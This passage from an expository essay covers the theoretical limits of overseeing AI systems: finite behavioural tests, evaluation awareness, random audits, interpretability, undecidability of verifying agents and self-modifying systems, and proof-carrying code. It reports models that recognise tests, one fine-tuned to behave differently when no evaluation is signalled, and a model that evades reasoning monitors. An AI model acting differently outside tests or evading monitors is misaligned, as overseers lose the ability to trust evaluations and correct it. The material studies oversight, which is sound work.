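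Once the adversary has listed 1 to n, the only new safe strings are numbers below −n. The adversary waits for the generator to output one of these, say −50. It then lists the numbers down to −50 as harmful and those up to 50 as permitted, and waits again. If at some stage the generator never outputs a suitable number, it fails there. If it always does, the limiting case is the true one, and the generator outputs harmful strings infinitely often.

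This result is a worst case over both languages and orders of examples, so it doesn't imply that a particular chatbot must produce harmful text. Anastasopoulos and colleagues say they don't aim to invalidate practical safety research. But their result refutes the idea that a long enough list of harmful examples will make any generator safe.

### No deadline and no signal

Even where success in the limit is possible, an overseer can't tell when a learner has reached it. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) points out that the round from which a generator is correct may depend on both the true language and the order of the examples, neither of which the overseer knows in advance. Stricter definitions require a round that doesn't depend on the order, or even on the language. The overseer also can't tell when the detectors have become correct, though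 with full labels one of their two verdicts becomes certain.

| Examples | When detection is possible | "It hallucinates" | "It does not hallucinate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements only | When a learner can identify every language in the collection | May change | May change |
| All statements, with correct labels | For every countable collection | Final | May change |

An overseer who has to approve a model needs the verdict in the last column, which is never final in either game. If the set of possible statements were finite, every statement would eventually be labeled, and if the detector had reported no error by then, that would be conclusive. But even a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 different strings of 20 words, so any real evaluation has to stop long before covering them all.

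### Policies that agree on every test

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers what an overseer can infer from a finite evaluation. A policy here gives the probability of each response, given the conversation so far and any signal about whether it is part of a test. The signal could be a phrase common in benchmarks or an unusually tidy set of files. The theorem has three assumptions:

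- The evaluator observes behaviour in only finitely many possible conversations.
- The policies under consideration include some that respond to the signal.
- Two of these policies agree in all the tested conversations and differ in others.

No test based on those conversations can then tell the two policies apart. A transcript's probability is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and the policy's responses, averaged over the possible signals. All of these are the same for both policies, so each transcript has the same probability under both, and so does any score computed from the transcripts, even if the evaluation is repeated.

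The proof is short because it relies mostly on the third assumption, but that assumption is very easy to satisfy. Suppose there are 1,020 possible requests, the model either complies with or refuses each, and the overseer has tested 1,000 of them. More than a million policies (2^20) are consistent with all the results, including one that makes the right choice on all 20 remaining requests and one that makes the wrong choice on all of them.

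If a signal helps a policy tell tests from real use, the policy can respond differently to the same request in each, and testing all 1,020 requests is no longer enough. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that have to cross a grid without touching lava. The 1,000 test layouts always have blue guardrails, but only half of the later ones do. One agent avoids lava everywhere, another needs the guardrails to find its way, and a third takes a risky shortcut whenever there are few guardrails. All three can pass every test, so the results don't show whether the overseer has the first agent, the second, which is only fragile, or the third, which pursues a different goal. Santos-Grueiro also used ordinary fine-tuning to produce a small language model that complies when a prompt openly signals an evaluation but behaves differently in equivalent contexts without that signal.

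The better the tests resemble real use, the less a policy can exploit the difference. Let I be the information that everything the model observes carries about whether it is in a test, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), with tests and real use equally likely. Santos-Grueiro proves that the probability of any response can differ between the two by at most

√(2I).

If the model's observations let it tell tests from real use only 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and the bound is 0.1. A harmful response that never occurs in testing could still occur in up to 10% of real cases. To lower that limit to 1%, the overseer would have to make the tests so realistic that the best possible guess was right only 50.5% of the time.

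### Models that recognise evaluations

Current models often recognise tests. In October 2025, Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when researchers were testing it. Forkast, a news site, reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research found signs of this "evaluation awareness" in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI's November 2026 system card for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, lists more signs of evaluation awareness among its main findings. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without mentioning it.

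These findings support the assumption that policies can respond to a test signal. They don't establish that the models behave worse when the signal is absent, because a model could recognise a test and still act as it would anywhere else. If a model also suspected a test in 41% of ordinary conversations, its suspicion wouldn't help distinguish tests from real use. But a low rate of visible suspicion isn't reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

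In September 2026, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### Random samples from real use

The theorem about finite tests rules out certainty about untested cases, but an overseer may be satisfied with a low failure rate. If a model fails in 0.1% of cases or more, the chance that 3,000 randomly chosen cases contain no failure is below 5%. Finding no failures in such a sample is good evidence that the rate is below 0.1%, whatever policy the model follows. Two policies may agree on the whole sample and differ elsewhere, but if they differed often in real use, a random sample would probably include a case where they differ.

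This also solves the weaker version of hallucination detection. An overseer who can have experts label 3,000 random outputs can estimate how often the model is wrong without identifying the language of all true statements. The overseer counts the errors directly, which avoids a problem with tests of whether a forecaster has knowledge, since an ignorant forecaster can often pass them.

The guarantee applies only to cases from the same source as the sample. Tests built from difficult requests help find faults, but they don't measure the failure rate in ordinary use, because such requests are not a random sample of all requests. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than an earlier model to "challenging requests drawn from production" and to others written by human testers. This is evidence of improvement only on hard cases.

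The overseer can remove the test signal completely by letting the model work normally and reviewing a random sample of its real conversations afterwards. Nothing in a conversation then indicates whether it will be reviewed. But a serious failure may already have caused harm by the time a reviewer finds it.

Random samples are also weak evidence about rare failures. If a model handles ten million requests a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 10,000 failures a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100 million, an overseer would need about 300 million cases without a failure. A sample from November can't reveal a fault that first appears in December, or one that only an attacker's carefully chosen request would trigger.

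### Assuming that simple policies are likelier

Most of the million policies that agree with the overseer's 1,000 tests look contrived. A policy that refuses harmful requests has a short description, and adding exceptions for a particular set of untested requests makes that description longer. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that the argument for many divergent policies assumes there are no "inductive biases or constraints" that would fix behaviour outside the tests. If training favours simple policies, the overseer can reasonably dismiss most of the alternatives.

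The argument depends entirely on this assumption, however. Suppose an exception takes ten more bits to describe, so that a simplicity prior makes the policy without it 1,024 times as likely as the policy with it. If both policies pass every test, the ratio stays at 1,024 to 1 however many tests there are, just as two hypotheses that make identical predictions keep their relative weights in a mixture.

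Evaluation awareness can also shorten the description of the exception. If a model already represents whether it is in a test, a rule such as "behave differently outside tests" might add only three bits, and the ratio would fall to 8 to 1. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how to measure the description length for a trained model, and a different programming language could easily change it by a few bits. Simplicity is a weak reason to ignore a policy that depends on whether the model is in a test, though it is a good reason to ignore arbitrary lists of exceptions.

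### Evidence from inside the model

If two policies agree on every test but differ elsewhere, their internal mechanisms must also differ. An overseer who can examine those mechanisms has evidence that the theorem does not account for. Santos-Grueiro accepts this but considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to robustly good behaviour rather than to a superficial rule or test-specific behaviour.

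A language model's internal states have already helped detect false statements. Karbasi and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on these states, using sentences labelled true or false. It did much better than methods based on the probabilities the model assigned to its words. But the classifier also learned from a finite set of labels, so its accuracy on unfamiliar statements is a separate question.

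Developers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, although this is not a direct record of its internal activity. This reasoning may be becoming less useful as evidence. According to the summary of OpenAI's system card quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitors of this reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Mowshowitz thinks monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage for now. Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra was easier to monitor from its actions alone than an earlier model, even though its reasoning was more opaque.

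Even an unreliable tool for examining a model's internal workings can give an overseer evidence that more tests can't. Suppose the overseer considers a policy that behaves well everywhere eight times as likely as one that behaves well only in tests. A tool raises an alarm for 80% of models with the bad policy and for 10% of those with the good one. If it raises no alarm, the odds in favour of the good policy rise from 8 to 1 to 36 to 1. More passed tests would leave the odds unchanged. The accuracy of this calculation depends on the two error rates, which researchers have to estimate on models whose policies they already know. If the bad policy is hidden in a different way in a new model, the tool may miss it much more than 20% of the time.

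## What can be proved about a learner before it is used

Tests and tools for examining a model give an overseer evidence, but they can't rule out a failure on an untested input. A proof can, because it covers every input. Some proofs about learners are easy, such as the proof that the copying predictor learns every sequence that repeats every three bits. It is harder to prove that a learner has very broad ability, or to find one procedure that gives the right verdict on every system.

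### No proof of very broad learning ability

For every n, some computable predictors learn all the sequences of Kolmogorov complexity up to n. Legg proves that for any formal system, there is an n beyond which the system cannot prove that any particular predictor does this, although infinitely many do.

The argument uses a short program that searches for proofs. For a fixed formal system, such as the standard axioms of set theory, and a number n, the program goes through all possible proofs in the system until it finds a proof that a specific predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It then outputs that predictor. The program contains the axioms, the code that checks proofs, and n. Only n varies, and writing it down takes little more than log₂ n bits. If the search succeeded, the program would therefore be a very short description of the predictor. But a predictor that learns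 all these sequences must have a complexity of about n or more. For large n these two facts conflict, so the search never succeeds.

Suppose the axioms and the code take 900 bits, and the constant in the complexity bound is 200. For n = 1,200, the search program is about 918 bits long, so it can't output a predictor of complexity above 918. Any predictor that learns everything up to 1,200 bits has a complexity above 1,000, so the program can't output one. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language, the limit is "in the order of 1000" bits, or about 125 characters of text.

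The missing information is h, the number of endless programs, which Legg's predictor for these sequences has to store. For n = 1,200 we could describe one version of the predictor for each possible h, and one of them would work, but no proof could establish which. Adding axioms raises the limit by only about as many bits as the new axioms take to write down.

Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". This is right for predictors that have to learn everything up to some high complexity. But it doesn't rule out proofs about narrower classes, and an overseer will rarely need a system that learns every pattern a 1,200-bit program can produce.

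### Whether a class can be learned at all

An overseer could ask the more basic question of whether any learner can learn the rules that a system is supposed to learn. Caro (2021), in *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability*, proves that no program can answer this for every class of rules.

In one of Caro's settings, the learner sees random labelled examples and must, with high probability, do almost as well as the best function in the class. The number of examples it needs may depend on the accuracy required, but not on the distribution the examples are drawn from. This is possible exactly when the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. A class of 1,000 functions has a VC dimension of at most nine, because ten inputs have 1,024 possible labellings.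 The class of all functions with finitely many 1s can label any finite set in every way, so its VC dimension is infinite.

Caro turns any program M into a class of functions that is finite if M halts and contains all the functions with finitely many 1s if M runs forever. In effect, the class grows for as long as M runs. The class is learnable if and only if M halts, so a program that recognised learnable classes would solve the halting problem. The same construction works for online learning and for learning from a teacher who picks the examples.

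A second construction produces a learnable class whose learnability can't be proved in a given formal system. The class is trivial if the system is consistent and highly complex if the system contains a contradiction. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that this class is learnable. Both results concern classes described by arbitrary programs, whereas a class of 1,000 functions can be proved learnable in one line.

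### From the halting problem to "this agent never does X"

Overseers usually care more about what a system will never do than about what it can learn. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) designs agents that accept correction and shutdown, then asks whether an overseer could verify an arbitrary agent, such as one that an attacker has modified.

Let X be any forbidden action and P any program. We can build an agent that runs P internally and takes no visible action unless P halts, in which case it performs X. A procedure that correctly determined, for every agent, whether it would ever perform X would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists. The agent in this proof doesn't learn anything, and its environment does nothing.

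*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The safe stays shut forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The code is short and easy to read, but proving that the program is safe would also prove the conjecture.

Nayebi extends the result to stronger oversight, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. The extension treats the oversight procedure as an oracle, possibly one that answers questions no program can answer. Even with the oracle, no overseer can determine for every agent that uses the same oracle whether it will perform X. The proof is the same, except that P may consult the oracle. The result depends on the agents having this access, because an overseer with sole access to a halting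 oracle could settle the question for every ordinary agent. But according to Nayebi, ordinary programs can check the transcripts of the original debate method, so debate doesn't supply such an oracle.

The problem becomes decidable if the overseer only asks whether the agent will perform X within the first H steps. If nothing is random, one run of H steps gives the answer. If the agent or its environment depends on coin tosses, the overseer can check every possible series of tosses, but there are already about 10^30 of them for 100 tosses.

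Nayebi proposes a faster method that samples random runs, and argues that it can keep the agent's weights and its users' data private. However, safety here requires X to have probability exactly zero, and sampling can't establish that. The proposed test passes an agent if the estimated frequency of X is below one quarter, so an agent that performs X in 1% of runs would almost certainly pass. Whether X has probability zero is still decidable, but the faster test gives only a statistical bound.

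### What checkable evidence can confirm

An overseer who can't decide every case might still hope to write complete rules. Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper with two rulebooks, one for programs it may run and one for programs it must refuse. Each entry needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a program can check in finite time. For example, the certificate that a program opens the safe could be the number of steps it takes to do so.

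| Requirement | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can certificates cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The first row follows from the agent that waits for P to halt. The second row follows from a program that publishes a 0 if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, the program runs P and publishes a 0 only if P halts. When P never halts, the outputs differ and the program leaks the secret, but no finite record is enough to prove this, because the run with secret 1 might just be slow.

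Pérez-Acle also proves that certificates can fully cover a rule about visible behaviour if and only if a finite record of events can settle it for good, as with "publishes a signed statement before acting". Rules of the form "never" or "eventually, for every request" do not qualify.

Any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program also fails to approve some safe program of about the rulebook's own length. This program searches the rulebook for a certificate of its own safety and does something unsafe if it finds one. If the rulebook contained such a certificate, it would have approved an unsafe program. It therefore contains none, so the program searches forever and is safe, but the rulebook can't approve it.

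The theorem assumes a language that can express any computation and programs that can run with no time limit. If every program must stop within T steps, the gatekeeper can check any of these rules by running the program for T steps, provided the third rule covers only a finite list of requests. No checker that is always right can be much faster in every case, because a program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. This is the diagonal construction with a checker in place of a predictor. Limiting memory doesn't help much either, since a machine with 100 bits of memory has 2^100 possible states.

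Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million short random programs. Of those that could be classified as safe or unsafe, about 1.6% were unsafe, and watching each program for 128 steps caught all of them. But every shortcut checker failed against the program written to defeat it. How far an overseer can rely on a checker therefore depends on where the programs come from. Results for random programs can't be assumed to hold for code from a system that has learned what its checker accepts.

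### Gates for systems that change themselves

The same problem arises when a system proposes changes to itself and an automated gate decides which to accept. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The counterexample is an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Even a gate that tosses coins can't be right with probability at least two thirds in every case.

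A time limit on each evaluation makes exact decisions possible again, but only about performance within the limit. Moser and colleagues show how far benchmark performance can diverge from real performance. Suppose a system can solve ten tasks, but all too slowly for a benchmark's time limit, so it scores zero. Each update makes the system fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, it scores five on the benchmark but can solve only five tasks in total. The gate's decisions about the benchmark were correct every time, and nobody attempted deception. An occasional evaluation with a longer limit would reveal the loss.

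In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) treats self-modification as any computable rule that turns one version of a system into the next. No algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, which then needs its own supervisor.

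The theorem about algorithms is sound, but these conclusions don't hold for every system. Suppose a fixed outer program runs a changing inner program and blocks one command. The system will never issue that command, however the inner program changes, as long as the inner program can't alter the outer one. A supervisor can also be less capable than the system if the system supplies a proof, because a short program can check a proof that was very hard to find.

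Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, derives a limit from statistics rather than computability. The paper's gate classifies each proposed modification as safe or unsafe from a few measured features. The overseer wants the expected number of unsafe acceptances to stay finite forever while the expected number of safe acceptances grows without limit. If safe and unsafe modifications overlap in their features, making the gate stricter also makes it reject more safe ones.

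Suppose the features reduce to a single score with a bell-shaped distribution, and safe modifications score one standard deviation higher on average. A gate that accepts one in 100 unsafe modifications can accept about nine in 100 safe ones, but a gate that accepts one in a million unsafe modifications can accept only about 87 in a million safe ones. Scrivens proves that if the rate of unsafe acceptances falls like 1/n^p for some p above 1, the expected number of safe acceptances is also finite.

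This result assumes continuous parameters, two stable distributions that overlap enough, and that kind of schedule. Under some slower schedules, a classifier can meet both conditions, although its total safe acceptances still grow very slowly when the scores are bell-shaped. The limit does not apply if the features perfectly separate safe modifications from unsafe ones.

Scrivens's alternative is a gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe. Suppose a robot's present controller stays at least one metre from every obstacle, and changing its parameters by a distance d moves its path by at most 10d metres. Every change smaller than 0.1 is then safe. This gate also gives yes-or-no answers, so the statistics of classification still apply to it. It avoids the limit because it uses all the parameters, and within that distance no unsafe changes overlap with the safe ones. It also confines the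 system to a small region around its present parameters until someone proves a new starting point safe.

In a test on the language model GPT-2, with 147,456 adjustable parameters, all 50 modifications sampled inside the region were safe. This meant that the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, stayed below twice its original value. But the bound on how quickly behaviour changes came from measurements, with a safety factor of five. Scrivens reports analytically derived bounds only for up to 17,408 parameters.

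### Programs that come with proofs

The main reply to these undecidability results is that an overseer can still prove some programs safe, even though no single procedure can settle every program. For example, if the program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture stops at one million, running it to the end proves that it never opens the safe.

An overseer can therefore refuse every program that arrives without a proof. This approach is called proof-carrying code, after a 1997 paper by George Necula. The programmer has to find the proof, which may be very difficult, but the overseer only has to check it. Pérez-Acle mentions a related mechanism in Linux, whose eBPF verifier admits extension programs only if it can prove them safe. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a self-improving program, applies the idea to changes in its own code, which it makes only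 after finding a proof that they will increase its expected utility.

If the proof system is sound, such a gate never accepts a program that violates the stated rule, but it also rejects infinitely many safe programs. Moser and colleagues derive the corresponding result for improvements, because a program can list all the provable improvements but not all the true ones. An overseer can often accept these rejections, since a programmer whose safe program fails the check can usually rewrite it in a form that is easier to prove safe, for instance by adding a time limit or removing an unnecessary instruction.

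Pérez-Acle makes this precise by separating the programs a gatekeeper must admit from those it may admit but need not. A gatekeeper that always gives an answer can do its job exactly when some decidable set contains all the programs it must admit and none that are forbidden. If the required programs all have a simple, recognisable form, the gatekeeper can check for that form and ignore the undecidable cases.

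### What a proof assumes about the world

A proof about a program guarantees only the stated property. Pérez-Acle's forbidden operation is a specified event, not a model of harm, so a program that never opens the safe might still persuade a person to open it. The rule about secrets compares what a program publishes, but not when it publishes it. A program that publishes the same numbers quickly for one secret and slowly for the other therefore satisfies the rule, although anyone who times it can tell the secrets apart.

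The proof also assumes that the machine runs the program as the language defines it. A hardware fault or an error in the compiler (the software that translates the program for the machine) can produce an action the proof rules out. The overseer must also trust the proof checker and the axioms.

If the property depends on the program's surroundings, the proof needs a model of them. Even a valid proof can rest on false assumptions about those surroundings. Moser and colleagues extend their exact results to agents that interact with an environment by assuming that there are finitely many actions and observations and that a program can compute the rewards and transition probabilities exactly. Scrivens's robot is proved safe only in the scenarios that someone listed, so a new obstacle requires a new proof. Nayebi's proof that corrigible agents benefit people assumes that the human overseer switches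 the agent off whenever its expected usefulness falls below that of shutdown.

The most important assumption in a proof about a learner is usually about the data. An overseer may be able to prove that a program never sends a certain command, whatever data it receives, because no part of its code can send it. But a proof that the program's predictions will become accurate must be limited to specified sources of data, since every computable predictor fails on its own diagonal sequence. For example, Laplace's rule provably converges to the true probability for any coin with a fixed bias, but the proof doesn't show that a real coin's bias will stay fixed.
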